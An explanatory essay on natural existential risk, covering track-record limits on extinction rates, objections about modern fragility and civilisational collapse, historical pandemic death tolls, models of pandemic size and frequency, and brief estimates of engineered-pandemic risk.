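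Large natural catastrophes are also rare enough to fit the limits. Asteroids at least 5 kilometres across strike about once in 6 million years, and there have been 18 mass extinctions in the past 541 million years, about one every 30 million. Very large volcanic eruptions are more frequent. One recent estimate puts eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material at about once in 17,000 years, far more often than the 1-in-87,000 limit. But few if any can have threatened the whole species, since humans survived the largest of the past 2 million years, at Toba in Indonesia.

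### Has the risk stayed the same?

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute accepts the basic calculation but objects that it may not apply to today's world. He agrees that most natural hazards have been roughly constant over human history, as it would be an odd coincidence if they had intensified just as civilisation appeared. But the way people live has changed, and therefore so has the harm a hazard can do to them.

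Baum's clearest example is solar storms. In 1859, a storm now named after the astronomer Richard Carrington disrupted telegraph systems. At any earlier time, it would have done almost no harm to people. Estimates of how often such storms occur range from once a century to once every 500 years, so humanity must have lived through between 400 and 2,000 of them. Surviving them is no evidence of how well a modern country would manage if a storm damaged its power grid, satellites and pipelines together. Baum cites studies that put the cost of a Carrington-sized storm as high as trillions of dollars, with recovery taking several years.

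A small asteroid could also do far more damage now than in the Stone Age, although the asteroids themselves are much the same. Baum suggests that a nuclear-armed state could mistake an asteroid's explosion for an attack and retaliate. He found seven incidents between 1990 and 2018 in which an object from space exploded or struck the Earth and prompted some kind of military reaction.

The survival record could easily fail to reveal a recent increase in the extinction rate. The general form of the 2019 model allows the rate to vary over time, but the limit then applies to its average over the whole period. If the rate had been constant for 199,800 years and then risen a hundredfold for the last 200, the average would increase by only about 10 per cent.

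Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already accepted most of this. They apply the limits only to risks that have stayed constant or declined, and they mention two possible exceptions, an asteroid that leads to nuclear retaliation and a disease that spreads through modern travel. They argue that the limits are still useful in such cases because they show how much modern conditions would have to add. Anyone who claims that natural disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year must believe that human activity has multiplied the natural risk by at least 14, or by at least 870 using the limit from the history of *Homo*. Human activity would then account for most of the danger, even if the pathogen came from a wild animal.

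Ord believes that, pandemics aside, changes in how humans live have probably made us safer. He says in the 80,000 Hours interview that for about 130,000 of the last 200,000 years, humans lived only in Africa, where a change in that one continent's climate might have wiped them out. They now live on many continents, grow many kinds of crops and have far better technology. He adds that humanity's long survival may offer slight reassurance about modern hazards, if people survived past disasters because they were resilient and not just because the disasters were rare.

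Baum and Ord may both be right, because they largely describe different outcomes. A population spread across the world is harder to exterminate, but people who depend on electricity and international trade have more to lose if those systems fail. Baum agrees that some natural risks have probably fallen and that, given humanity's long survival, a natural hazard that is both common and unsurvivable is very unlikely.

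In their 2025 review, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins leave this disagreement open. They cite the limit of 1 in 870,000 a year, then Baum's warning that it leaves out the fragility of modern civilisation. The limit they cite looks the most reassuring of any in the 2019 paper, and it depends on both the less cautious test and the longest record.

### How much does collapse matter?

Baum also objects that, even if the risk of extinction had never changed, humanity's survival would be weak evidence about the risk of collapse. For about 95 per cent of the last 200,000 years, there was no civilisation to collapse. A disaster that would bring down a modern state might have meant a few hard years for a band of hunter-gatherers, and would probably have left no archaeological trace. Disasters large enough to cause a collapse should also be more common than those large enough to cause extinction, because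 small asteroids and eruptions are more frequent than large ones.

Whether this changes the overall picture depends on how bad a collapse would be compared with extinction. Baum expresses the comparison as a weight, w. For any catastrophe c:

w(c) = expected loss of future value from c ÷ expected loss of future value from human extinction

A weight of 1 means the catastrophe would be as bad as extinction in the long run, while a weight near 0 means it would hardly matter by comparison. If the survivors of a collapse had a 95 per cent chance of rebuilding everything and a 5 per cent chance of never recovering, and the delay itself did little harm, the weight would be about 0.05. A collapse with an annual probability of 1 in 1,000 would then count as much as a 1 in 20,000 annual risk of extinction. That is more than four times the limit of 1 in 87,000, so natural collapse could be a larger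 problem than natural extinction even if recovery was very likely. With a weight of 0.001, the same collapse would count only as much as a one-in-a-million annual risk of extinction.

These calculations give great importance to the distant future. People who care mainly about the present and the next few decades should give collapse a much higher weight. In Baum's example, a catastrophe that kills half the world's population might then have a weight of about 0.5. So anyone who rejects the view that extinction is uniquely bad has even less reason to be reassured by the track-record argument.

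### Would the survivors rebuild?

According to Baum, Bostrom and Ord both argue briefly that survivors would very probably recover fully in most cases. He contrasts this with a more detailed and less optimistic analysis that he and several colleagues published in 2019, but he does not try to settle the matter.

Bostrom suggests that a recovery might be prevented if the catastrophe permanently destroyed some essential resource or if the human gene pool degenerated beyond repair. Someone might also discover a weapon so easy to make that tiny groups could bring down any civilisation, and the knowledge might be impossible to erase. The shortage of easily reached fuel and minerals, which he raised in 2002, would be another obstacle.

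Bostrom is more sceptical about an endless cycle of collapse and recovery. The longer the cycle continues, the greater the chance that some civilisation will either escape it by reaching technological maturity or collapse so badly that its people die out. He also asks why we would find ourselves in the first cycle if such cycles are common. This argument relies on the same kind of disputed reasoning about observers as the anthropic shadow, so it is weak evidence on its own.

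Baum replies that solar storms might keep such a cycle going. He cites a proposal that a civilisation has limited time between major storms to protect its infrastructure or settle beyond its home planet. If it fails, the next storm could destroy its technology without killing the species, and the survivors would have to start again. Other natural or human-caused hazards could contribute to the same pattern.

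There is little evidence that a storm could do this. One about as strong as the Carrington event occurred in 1921, when electricity was already in wide use, and industrial society carried on. Baum himself says the economic studies do not point to a collapse, although none has examined the question directly. He also mentions stronger storms in 660 BCE, 775 and 994, long before there was a power grid to damage. A cycle would last only if each new civilisation also failed to learn from the one before, even though protecting a grid from storms is much easier than rebuilding it.

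No advanced global civilisation has ever collapsed, so nobody can test either view of recovery against a real case. Given so much uncertainty, Baum thinks it may be a mistake to assume that the weight of a collapse is close to either 0 or 1, and that the risk of a natural collapse may matter morally as long as the weight is not close to 0.

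## How deadly and how frequent are natural pandemics?

The long survival of *Homo sapiens* is evidence against a high chance of extinction, but people have lived through many smaller disasters, and disease caused some of the largest. A few natural pandemics may each have killed about a tenth of humanity. The 1918 influenza, HIV and COVID-19 each killed between about 0.2 and 5 per cent of the world's population, and the other influenza pandemics of the past century killed far fewer people. Historians and epidemiologists dispute nearly all of these tolls, and estimates for the older pandemics differ several-fold.

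### The historical record

The Justinianic plague broke out in Egypt in 541 and returned in waves until about 750. Ancient DNA has confirmed that it was caused by *Yersinia pestis*, the bacterium that later caused the Black Death, but the death toll remains uncertain. According to *Modeling the Justinianic Plague*, some historians believe the plague killed a quarter to a half of the Eastern Roman Empire within a few years, or 15 to 100 million people. Others find no sign of such a loss in the inscriptions of the period or in pollen from lake beds, which can reveal whether people stopped farming.

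The upper figure is hard to believe. If 100 million people were half of the empire, it had 200 million inhabitants, about as many as demographers usually estimate for the whole world at that time. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse* gives a much lower toll of 5.6 million for the first wave, or 20 per cent of the empire, which implies a population of only 28 million. But this estimate applies Constantinople's death rate to the whole empire, and the crowded capital may have suffered more than the countryside. *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention* reports that the plague killed about 19 per cent of the world's population. If the world had 200 million people, that would be 38 million deaths, more than the 28 million people implied for the entire empire.

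The Black Death reached Europe in 1347 and, by common estimates, killed a third to a half of the continent's people. If Europe had about 80 million of the world's 400 million inhabitants, 27 to 40 million Europeans died, or 7 to 10 per cent of humanity. Deaths in Asia and North Africa would raise the total, but there is less evidence for them.

The plague bacterium does not seem to have been unusually dangerous in itself. *Plagued by the Past, Pressed by the Present* describes bacterial DNA from the teeth of people who died of plague in London between 1348 and 1350. This DNA differs from that of today's strains by only a few mutations. The review therefore attributes the high death rate to the environment, the animals that carried the disease and people's susceptibility.

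The epidemics that followed the European arrival in the Americas in 1492 killed a larger share of those exposed than any others on record. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite an estimate by Koch and colleagues that diseases carried by colonists killed 90 per cent of the indigenous population. If that population was 60 million in 1492, which is within the wide range historians have proposed, 54 million people died, or about 11 per cent of a world population of 500 million. The main uncertainty is the size of the original population, but deaths from disease are also hard to separate from those caused by war, forced labour and hunger. The losses came from several diseases over many decades.

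Estimates for the influenza of 1918 to 1920 range from 17.4 million to 100 million deaths, even though many countries kept official records by then. A 1920s calculation gave 21.5 million, and a 1991 paper gave 24.7 to 39.3 million. Johnson and Mueller (2002), in *Updating the accounts*, raised the figure to about 50 million and thought the true toll might be twice as high. They argue that the recorded numbers are far too low because many deaths went unregistered, records went missing and doctors misdiagnosed the cause.

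Japan's death registers yield a toll of 257,000 to 481,000 for the 1918–19 influenza pandemic, or less than 0.9 per cent of the population. *Deaths Associated with Influenza Pandemic of 1918–19, Japan* (Chandra, 2013) instead uses population counts for each prefecture, and estimates a loss of about 2 million people, or 3.7 per cent. Population loss can include births that never happened, but these are unlikely to explain a gap of more than fourfold.

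*Reassessing the Global Mortality Burden of the 1918 Influenza Pandemic* (Spreeuwenberg, Kroneman and Paget, 2018) gives the lowest recent estimate, 17.4 million deaths, based on mortality data from 13 countries and the records of British India. Their research institute, Nivel, calls tolls above 25 million unrealistic in its summary, *The 1918 influenza pandemic resulted in less than 20 million global deaths* (2018).

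Estimates of the worldwide death toll of the 1918 influenza pandemic depend heavily on India. In *Pandemic risk*, Fan, Jamison and Summers (2018) cite studies that put Indian deaths at 14 million. They find a worldwide total of only 20 million implausible, because India would then have had 70 per cent of the deaths with 18 per cent of the population. However, death rates varied widely between countries, and China's seems to have been low, so India's large share does not rule out the lower total.

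HIV has killed more people than COVID-19, but over more than 40 years. UNAIDS's *Global HIV statistics* (2026) puts the total at 44.2 million, with a range of 33.8 to 61.1 million. Annual deaths peaked at 2.1 million in 2004 and fell to 570,000 in 2025 as more people received treatment.

Countries reported 7.0 million deaths from COVID-19 between 2020 and 2023. WHO's *World Health Statistics 2026* estimates 22.1 million excess deaths in those years, meaning deaths from all causes above the number that earlier trends would predict. Some of these people died of other conditions because the pandemic disrupted their medical care. *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories* estimates that COVID-19 itself caused 18.0 million deaths.

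The two estimates differ most for 2023. WHO estimates 3.3 million excess deaths that year, while the other study estimates only 797,000 deaths from COVID-19. WHO thinks many deaths from the disease went unreported in 2023 because testing had declined. The uncertainty is unlikely to disappear soon, because WHO has meaningful information on the cause of death for only about 12 million of the 61 million people who died that year.

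The table compares the death tolls with the world population. The populations before 1918 are assumed round numbers, and the 1918 figure of 1.8 billion comes from Our World in Data.

| Pandemic | Estimated deaths | Share of world population |
|---|---:|---:|
| Justinianic plague | 5.6 million in the first wave; 38 million or more on high estimates | 3 to 19 per cent or more |
| Black Death, Europe only | 27 to 40 million | 7 to 10 per cent |
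| Epidemics in the Americas after 1492 | About 54 million | About 11 per cent |
| Influenza, 1918 to 1920 | 17.4 to 100 million | 1 to 5.4 per cent |
| HIV, to 2025 | 33.8 to 61.1 million | About 0.5 per cent of today's population |
| COVID-19, 2020 to 2023 | 18.0 to 22.1 million | 0.2 to 0.3 per cent |

### What sets the death toll?

The share of a population that a pandemic kills is the share infected multiplied by the infection fatality rate, the proportion of infected people who die. The share infected depends largely on the basic reproduction number, R0, which is the average number of people one infected person would infect if nobody were immune. An epidemic can grow only if R0 is above 1.

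The simplest model assumes that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, that nobody is immune at the start, that nobody changes their behaviour, and that no one catches the disease twice. Let z be the share of people who have caught it by the end. Each of them has enough contact with others to infect R0 people, so the average person is exposed R0 × z times during the epidemic. If these exposures happen at random, the chance of having none is e<sup>−R0·z</sup>. The people with no exposures are the ones who escape infection, so 1 − z = e<sup>−R0·z</sup>. Rearranging this gives the final-size equation:

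z = 1 − e<sup>−R0·z</sup>

Because z is on both sides of the equation, the easiest way to solve it is to guess a value and improve it. With R0 = 2, a guess of 0.8 gives 1 − e<sup>−1.6</sup>, or 0.798. Putting the result back into the equation a few times gives 0.797, so about 80 per cent of people would catch the disease without countermeasures.

New infections begin to fall once 50 per cent of the population has been infected. By then, half of the people a patient could have infected are already immune or dead, so each patient infects only one other person. But so many people are infectious at that point that they pass the disease to another 30 per cent of the population before the epidemic ends.

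For a tenth of humanity to die, the fatality rate would have to be 0.1 ÷ 0.797, or about 12.5 per cent. In a world of 8 billion people, 6.4 billion would be infected and 800 million would die. The next table repeats the calculation for other values of R0.

| R0 | Share infected | Fatality rate at which a tenth of humanity dies | People who escape infection, out of 8 billion |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
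| 1.5 | 58 per cent | 17 per cent | 3.3 billion |
| 2 | 80 per cent | 12.5 per cent | 1.6 billion |
| 3 | 94 per cent | 10.6 per cent | 480 million |
| 5 | 99.3 per cent | 10.1 per cent | 56 million |
| 10 | 99.995 per cent | 10.0 per cent | 360,000 |
| 15 | 99.99997 per cent | 10.0 per cent | 2,400 |

Once R0 is above about 3, a more contagious disease would hardly kill more people unless it was also more lethal.

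The influenza of 1918 was much less lethal than the disease in the example. Humphreys (2018), in *The influenza of 1918*, writes that it made a third of the world's population ill and infected nearly everyone. If 50 million people died, that was about 8 per cent of those who fell ill but only about 3 per cent of those infected. *Reviewing the History of Pandemic Influenza* gives a more cautious estimate, that the virus infected over half of humanity. The same number of deaths would then mean an infection fatality rate of up to 5.4 per cent.

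Real epidemics usually infect fewer people than the equation predicts, because some people are already immune and others avoid contact once they know of the danger. *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) cites modelling in which COVID-19 would have killed up to eight times as many people in some countries if nobody had tried to contain it. The fatality rate can also rise when hospitals are full or patients are already hungry.

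### How often do severe pandemics occur?

Fan and colleagues estimated a 1.6 per cent chance each year of an influenza pandemic that kills more than 0.1 per cent of humanity, or about 8 million people today. That is an average of one every 63 years. If the risk is the same every year, the chance of at least one such pandemic in a century is about 80 per cent (1 − 0.984<sup>100</sup>).

The estimated 1.6 per cent annual chance of a pandemic that kills more than 0.1 per cent of the world's population is higher than a simple count of past pandemics would give. Of the seven influenza pandemics between 1700 and 2000 for which death tolls were found, only the one in 1918 killed more than 0.1 per cent. The other six each killed between 0.03 and 0.08 per cent. One pandemic above 0.1 per cent in 300 years is a rate of about 0.3 per cent a year. At 1.6 per cent a year, we would expect about five in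 that time.

The higher figure comes from a commercial model of influenza in the United States, built for insurers. Fan and colleagues fitted a curve to its results and treated a pandemic that kills 4 in every 10,000 Americans as equivalent to one that kills 10 in every 10,000 people worldwide. If s is the number of deaths per 10,000 Americans, the annual chance of a pandemic at least that severe is:

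r(s) = (1 + 5.4s)<sup>−4/3</sup>

With s = 4, the result is 1.6 per cent. The three researchers call their choices conservative but mention a newer model that predicts substantially fewer deaths. Their estimate may still be about right for pandemics in general. The early tolls are uncertain, and both COVID-19 and HIV killed more than 0.1 per cent of humanity, although HIV took decades.

Marani and colleagues used a longer list that covers many diseases. They gathered records of 476 epidemics since 1600 and based their curve on the 395 that occurred by 1945. They left out later epidemics because vaccines or drugs might have ended them early, and left out HIV and COVID-19 because both were still under way. They had death tolls and durations for 182 of the 395. Another 108 killed fewer than 10,000 people, and for each of the remaining 105 they knew only its date and duration.

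They measured the intensity of each epidemic, i, as deaths per 1,000 people in the world per year. For the 1918 influenza, i was 5.7. They then fitted a generalised Pareto distribution, a formula often used for extreme events, which gives the chance that an epidemic will be more intense than i:

H(i) = 0.38 × (1 + 1.40 × (i − 0.001) ÷ 0.0113)<sup>−1/1.40</sup>

The formula includes 0.38 because only 38 per cent of the epidemics had an intensity above 0.001, the lowest value it covers. For i = 5.7, H is about 0.0035, so roughly one epidemic in 285 would be as intense as the 1918 influenza.

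How often an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza occurs depends on how many epidemics begin each year, a number that has varied ninefold since 1600. The team calculates that at the high rate of new epidemics around 1918, one this intense would occur every 91 years on average. At the 2000 to 2019 rate, the average is 400 years. The team expects an epidemic at least as bad as COVID-19, which was far less intense, about once in 59 years.

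Fan and colleagues use a range of 100 to 200 years for a pandemic like that of 1918, so the two estimates differ by a factor of two to four. They are somewhat closer for less severe pandemics. By Marani's formula, an epidemic that kills at a rate of 0.1 per cent of humanity a year should occur roughly once in 120 years. That gives a nearly 60 per cent chance of one in a century, compared with 80 per cent from Fan and colleagues. The comparison is approximate because Fan and colleagues count total deaths from influenza, while Marani's formula is based on how fast any new epidemic kills.

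Marani and colleagues give a 95 per cent confidence interval of 332 to 489 years for their 400-year estimate. This interval is too narrow to cover every source of error. They calculated it by randomly varying the intensity of each past epidemic by up to 50 per cent, but Chandra revised the Japanese toll by a factor of more than four. Their list of epidemics also begins in 1600, so it leaves out the Black Death and the first century of epidemics in the Americas.

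### Heavy tails

Both curves have heavy tails, meaning the probability of an event falls only slowly as its severity rises. Human height has a thin tail. Some people are 20 per cent taller than average, but nobody is twice as tall. But the worst epidemics have killed thousands of times as many people as a typical one.

Fan and colleagues show how much the choice of curve matters by comparing their heavy-tailed curve with an exponential one, whose tail is much thinner. They adjusted both to give the same expected number of deaths from severe pandemics. For a pandemic like that of 1918, the curves give similar average intervals of 175 and 150 years. For one that kills 30 in every 10,000 Americans, and perhaps 100 million people worldwide, the heavy-tailed curve gives 875 years and the exponential one gives 27 million years. Fan and colleagues chose the heavy-tailed curve because its estimate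 is much closer to the 1,000 years given by the insurers' model.

The distribution of pandemic deaths has a heavy tail, so a few terrible years account for most of the expected deaths. Fan and colleagues estimate that pandemic influenza will kill an average of 720,000 people a year over the long run, and that about 680,000 of those deaths will come from pandemics above the 0.1 per cent threshold. An average based only on a few quiet decades would be far too low.

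In a conference abstract from April 2021, Marani and colleagues extended such a curve to disasters far worse than any in the data. They estimated that a pandemic that killed most of the world's population would occur at least once every 12,000 years on average, even if a vaccine or treatment became available after a year. The main text of their published article does not repeat this estimate.

To kill half of humanity in a year, an epidemic would need nearly 90 times the intensity of the 1918 influenza, the most intense on the list. Under the formula, each doubling of intensity makes an epidemic about 40 per cent less likely, whether the doubling is from one million deaths a year to two million or from half of humanity to all of it. The formula also gives a positive probability that an epidemic would kill at a rate of twice the world's population a year. It must therefore fail at some intensity,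 but we cannot tell from the data where, because no epidemic on the list came close to such intensities.

A curve could also underestimate the danger. The 1918 influenza was the worst event since 1600, but it is not an upper limit, because the Black Death killed a larger share of humanity.

### Could a natural pandemic end humanity?

ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins know of no credible work that describes a plausible way for a natural pandemic to be the main cause of human extinction. The disease would have to reach nearly everyone in the world and leave almost all of them dead or infertile.

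The final-size equation implies that even if a disease with an R0 of 5 killed everyone it infected, 56 million people would escape infection. With an R0 of 10, about 360,000 would escape. The number falls to a few thousand only at an R0 of around 15, which is typical of measles. That might be too few for humanity to recover if the survivors were scattered across the world.

No known disease is both that contagious and that lethal. Measles kills only a small minority of the people it infects. Rabies kills almost everyone who develops symptoms, but people hardly ever pass it to one another. Untreated HIV is also nearly always fatal but spreads only through certain kinds of contact.

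There are biological reasons to think the combination is unlikely. A disease that kills within days gives each patient little time to infect others, but some deadly diseases, such as HIV, can spread for years before they kill. People also differ genetically in their resistance to disease, and a few carry a gene variant that makes them highly resistant to most strains of HIV. As a population shrinks, the survivors usually meet fewer people, so each patient infects fewer others and the epidemic may die out before it reaches everyone. The simple equation leaves out these effects.

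Remoteness does not reliably protect communities from pandemics. Humphreys writes that the 1918 influenza spread to the most isolated communities in the world, long before most of them had regular contact with distant cities.

The Americas after 1492 came closer to the worst case than anywhere else for which we have good evidence. Several new diseases struck people who had no immunity, often during conquest and forced labour, and about one person in ten survived. Many societies disappeared, but the population did not die out.

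ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite a finding that disease contributed to 3.7 per cent of known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008. This figure is a poor guide to the risk for humans, because species with small ranges or few members are much easier to wipe out than 8 billion people living on every inhabited continent.

They find it more plausible that a pandemic could contribute to extinction alongside other disasters. If it left too few people to run power stations and deliver food, cities could quickly become uninhabitable, and the survivors would be less able to deal with another disaster. If a famine had already reduced humanity to 8,000 people, a disease that killed half of them might leave too few to recover, though it would first have to spread between groups that rarely met.

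The Justinianic plague may have set off a milder chain of this kind. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse* describes how the loss of workers cut harvests and led to famine, while trade collapsed and falling tax revenue left the empire short of money for its army. If the death toll was lower, as sceptics argue, the plague explains less of this. In the longer run, the labour shortage raised wages, so surviving workers were better off than before.

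## What has modern life done to the pandemic hazard?

Modern life gives animal pathogens more chances to reach people and spreads them farther and faster. It has also brought vaccines, disease surveillance and a population so large that hardly any outbreak could reach everyone. The combined effect on natural pandemics is hard to measure, because some changes affect how often outbreaks start and others affect how many people die in them. Biotechnology has also made engineered pandemics possible, and Ord considers these far more dangerous than natural ones.

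### Contact with animals

Most new human diseases come from animals. Baum thinks the danger from wildlife may be greater now than in early human history, because a larger population has more contact with wild animals. Pathogens can also cross to people in factory farms, a source he places in a grey area between natural and anthropogenic. If contact doubled and nothing else changed, about twice as many diseases would reach people, but the typical one would be no deadlier.

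Diseases passed from livestock to farmers long before industrialization, though modern farms hold far more animals. DNA from more than 1,300 prehistoric people suggests that farming and herding had begun a new era of disease at least 6,500 years ago (University of Copenhagen, 2025).

It is harder to establish whether outbreaks have become more frequent. Stephens (2021) considers it most likely that the frequency of large outbreaks is stable or increasing, but warns that detection and reporting have improved in many regions over the same period. *Large pandemics are statistically more likely than we thought*, Duke-NUS's summary of the study by Marani and colleagues, extends a trend from the past 50 years and projects that new disease outbreaks will probably become three times as likely in the coming decades. In the study's records, however, new epidemics were more than four times as frequent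 around 1918 as between 2000 and 2019, so the 50-year trend may not last.

*Natural Spillover Risk and Disease Outbreaks* disputes the evidence behind a well-known call to spend about $20 billion a year on preventing spillover, the passage of a pathogen from animals to people. The call was based on an estimate that outbreaks caused by spillover kill an average of 3.3 million people a year. Including the 1918 influenza raises that average almost tenfold, and the estimate also includes HIV, which spread for decades and is not usually considered an acute outbreak.

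The criticism is fair if anyone takes 3.3 million as the death toll of an ordinary year. But pandemic deaths have a heavy tail, so an average that left out 1918 would also be misleading. We can't tell from either average whether the risk is growing.

### Cities and air travel

Crowding raises R0 because each patient meets more people. Suppose a disease has an R0 of 0.8 among scattered villages. One case leads to an average of 0.8 more, then 0.64, and so on, for an average total of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8), or five cases including the first. If people in a city have 50 per cent more contacts, R0 rises to 1.2, and by the final-size equation the disease could infect 31 per cent of the population.

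The same increase in contacts would make much less difference to a disease that already spreads well. For a disease with an R0 of 3, it would raise the share of people infected only from 94 to 99 per cent. Cities therefore matter most for diseases that would have died out in the countryside.

Aircraft mainly make pandemics spread faster. The 1918 influenza reached some of the most isolated communities in the world without aircraft. But an outbreak on a long sea voyage might end before the ship reached port, whereas an infected air passenger can cross the world before feeling ill. Countries therefore have less time to prepare, and developers have less time to make a vaccine before the disease spreads worldwide.

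### Dependence on supply chains

A pandemic can also harm people who never catch the disease. Baum cites work on how a shortage of workers could disrupt supply chains and threaten the food supply. He adds that a disease with lasting neurological effects might leave too few people able to maintain a complex civilisation.

ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins describe a "wildfire" scenario, proposed by Gopal and colleagues, in which one or more pandemics disrupt food, water, power and law enforcement until civilisation collapses. Gopal and colleagues think such a scenario would most likely involve a pathogen that people had modified.

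COVID-19 disrupted trade and production, but Baum notes that it did not threaten the collapse of civilisation. Most of those who died were past working age, so it was a limited test of how societies cope with losing workers. The 1918 influenza killed unusually many young adults, and industrial countries kept functioning. But their economies depended less on distant suppliers than today's do, and a larger share of their people lived on farms.

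Some dependencies that a pandemic could disrupt do not exist yet. If countries cooled the planet by injecting particles into the upper atmosphere, they would have to keep replacing the particles. Baum describes a "double catastrophe" in which a pandemic stops the injections and temperatures rise abruptly.

### Medicine, surveillance and numbers

Clean water and sewers have largely ended cholera and typhoid epidemics in rich countries, but they do little against diseases that spread through the air. Antibiotics may help more in an influenza pandemic, because many who died in the 1918 pandemic also had bacterial pneumonia.

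Surveillance can stop an outbreak even when doctors have no vaccine. In 2003, health workers contained SARS, a new coronavirus disease, after about 8,000 cases and nearly 800 deaths, mainly by finding and isolating patients. Patients usually became most infectious after they were clearly ill, which gave health workers time to isolate them. People can pass on COVID-19 before they have symptoms, and the same methods failed to contain it in most countries.

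COVID-19 vaccines saved millions of lives, but estimates of how many vary widely. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson et al., 2022) estimated that vaccines prevented 19.8 million deaths in that year. Fitting the model to reported COVID-19 deaths instead of excess deaths lowered the estimate to 14.4 million. *Global Estimates of Lives and Life-Years Saved by COVID-19 Vaccination During 2020-2024* (Ioannidis et al., 2025) put the number at only about 2.5 million from 2020 to 2024.

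Nobody can observe how many people would have died without vaccines, so each estimate depends on assumptions about how deadly the infection was and how well the vaccines worked. Saving even 2.5 million lives would be a major achievement. But mass vaccination began almost a year after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and a faster or deadlier pandemic could do most of its damage in that time.

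Population growth can make pandemics more frequent, because it gives diseases more opportunities to start, but it has also made it harder for a disease to cause human extinction. If there were about 5 million people before farming, a disease would have had to kill 99.84 per cent of them to leave 8,000 alive. Today it would have to kill 99.9999 per cent to leave the same number.

### Could a lethal outbreak have left no trace?

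Manheim (2018), in *Questioning estimates of natural pandemic risk*, argues that the probability of very large natural pandemics is more uncertain than earlier analyses and the historical record suggest. Earlier analysts concluded that such pandemics must be rare because they found almost none in the past. Manheim objects that the historical data are affected by selection bias and that the underlying risk has changed over time.

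Baum argues that a terrible disease might once have killed a small, isolated population and disappeared with it, leaving no clear archaeological record. The same disease could now cause a global catastrophe. Humanity's long survival would therefore be consistent even with a high risk of extinction from natural pandemics today.

Suppose such a disease appeared once every 1,000 years and each time wiped out a band of 30 hunter-gatherers. Over 200,000 years, humanity would have lost 200 bands, or 6,000 people, and archaeologists would probably never know. If each of these diseases could now reach and kill everyone, the annual risk of extinction would be 1 in 1,000. That is 87 times the limit of 1 in 87,000 from the track-record argument.

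On this view, only the years since people connected the continents are useful evidence. By the 1-in-10 test, the roughly five centuries since 1492 rule out only annual extinction rates above about 1 in 220.

Epidemics can destroy small communities. The Conversation describes research on epidemics that followed first contact with outsiders. Many people died, and survivors could lose their potential marriage partners. Few children were born, and the communities often did not remain viable.

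But a disease that can destroy a band cannot necessarily destroy the species. If it infects all 30 members and each has a 90 per cent chance of dying, the chance that they all die is 0.9<sup>30</sup>, or about 4 per cent. If the same disease infected all 8 billion people alive today, about 800 million would survive. Members of a band also share food and shelter, so a disease could infect all of them without being contagious enough to reach nearly everyone on Earth.

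Recent evidence also shows that small prehistoric outbreaks can leave a trace. *Lethal plague outbreaks in Lake Baikal hunter-gatherers 5,500 years ago* (Macleod, Seersholm and colleagues, 2026) reports DNA from the plague bacterium in 18 of 46 people (39 per cent) from four Siberian cemeteries. The true share may be higher, because a similar search among known plague victims in medieval London detected the bacterium in only 20 per cent of samples.

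The infections came in two phases, four to six centuries apart, probably after the bacterium passed from marmots to people. Radiocarbon dates and family trees suggest that the first outbreak lasted less than a generation. At the two sites with several detected cases, deaths peaked at ages 7.5 to 11, unlike at other cemeteries in the region. One grave held three girls aged four to nine, all infected and probably related.

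These people hunted and fished, and the only animals they kept were dogs. Macleod and colleagues conclude that a serious outbreak did not require dense settlement or livestock. Houldcroft and Underdown (2023) note in *Infectious disease in the Pleistocene* that researchers have traditionally linked epidemics to the rise of farming.

The discovery only partly answers Manheim. We cannot work out from a cemetery what share of the community died, because it holds only the dead. Someone also survived to bury these people with the customary grave goods, and if everyone had died, there might have been no graves to find.

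Later strains of the same bacterium, which had gained the genes that let fleas spread bubonic plague, reached a more connected world. They caused the Black Death, which killed perhaps a tenth of humanity. This supports Manheim's view that a disease can do far more harm when people are connected. Yet at least half of Europe's population survived the Black Death without vaccines or antibiotics.

Manheim gives a good reason not to treat 200,000 years of human survival as a firm limit on the risk from natural pandemics. To expect extinction, we would also need to believe that nature could produce a disease with a combination of extreme contagiousness and lethality not seen in any known disease. A natural pandemic could kill hundreds of millions without that combination, and the ancient record provides little reassurance about that risk.

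### Was COVID-19 an ancient or a modern hazard?

Investigators still do not know for certain whether COVID-19 began with an infected animal or in a laboratory, so its trigger may have been either ancient or modern.

In its June 2025 assessment of COVID-19's origins, WHO's Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens concluded that most of the available evidence supported a natural spillover, either directly from bats or through another animal. The group could not investigate or rule out a laboratory accident because China had not provided the information it requested. The missing material included hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, and information about work and safety at the city's laboratories.

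A laboratory accident would not necessarily mean that anyone had altered the virus, because a researcher could have caught an unmodified bat virus from a sample. In that case, the pandemic would be natural in the sense that its pathogen arose in nature, even though modern laboratory work triggered it. Many researchers suspect that the influenza virus that spread in 1977 came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial, because it was nearly identical to strains from around 1950.

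Knowing the origin matters mainly for preventing the next pandemic. While it remains unknown, governments have reason both to change the wildlife trade and to make laboratories safer.

### Engineered pandemics

Ord puts the existential risk from engineered pandemics over the next century at 1 in 30, more than 300 times his estimate for natural ones. He points out that biotechnology is advancing quickly and that many more people can now use it. States have run large biological weapons programmes, and ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins add that falling costs could eventually let small groups acquire catastrophic weapons. Few groups would want to cause a global catastrophe, but the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had near-apocalyptic beliefs and tried to develop a biological weapon.

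Evolution also does not favour pathogens for killing as many people as possible, but a person designing a weapon might aim to do that. The biological reasons to doubt that a natural disease could cause extinction are therefore less reassuring when the disease is engineered.

*Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse* reports an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford. Participants gave a 5 per cent chance that a natural pandemic would kill more than a billion people by 2100 and a 10 per cent chance that an engineered one would. For extinction, the figures were 0.05 per cent and 2 per cent. They thought an engineered pandemic was only twice as likely as a natural one to kill more than a billion people, but 40 times as likely to kill everyone.

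*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) estimates that research that makes pathogens more dangerous has a 0.016 to 0.8 per cent chance of causing a pandemic each year, or 1.6 to 55 per cent over a century. The paper starts from an earlier assessment, which put the annual chance that an accident in the United States would cause a pandemic at 0.002 to 0.1 per cent. It doubles this to include deliberate misuse, then multiplies it by four on the assumption that a quarter of such research takes place in the United States.

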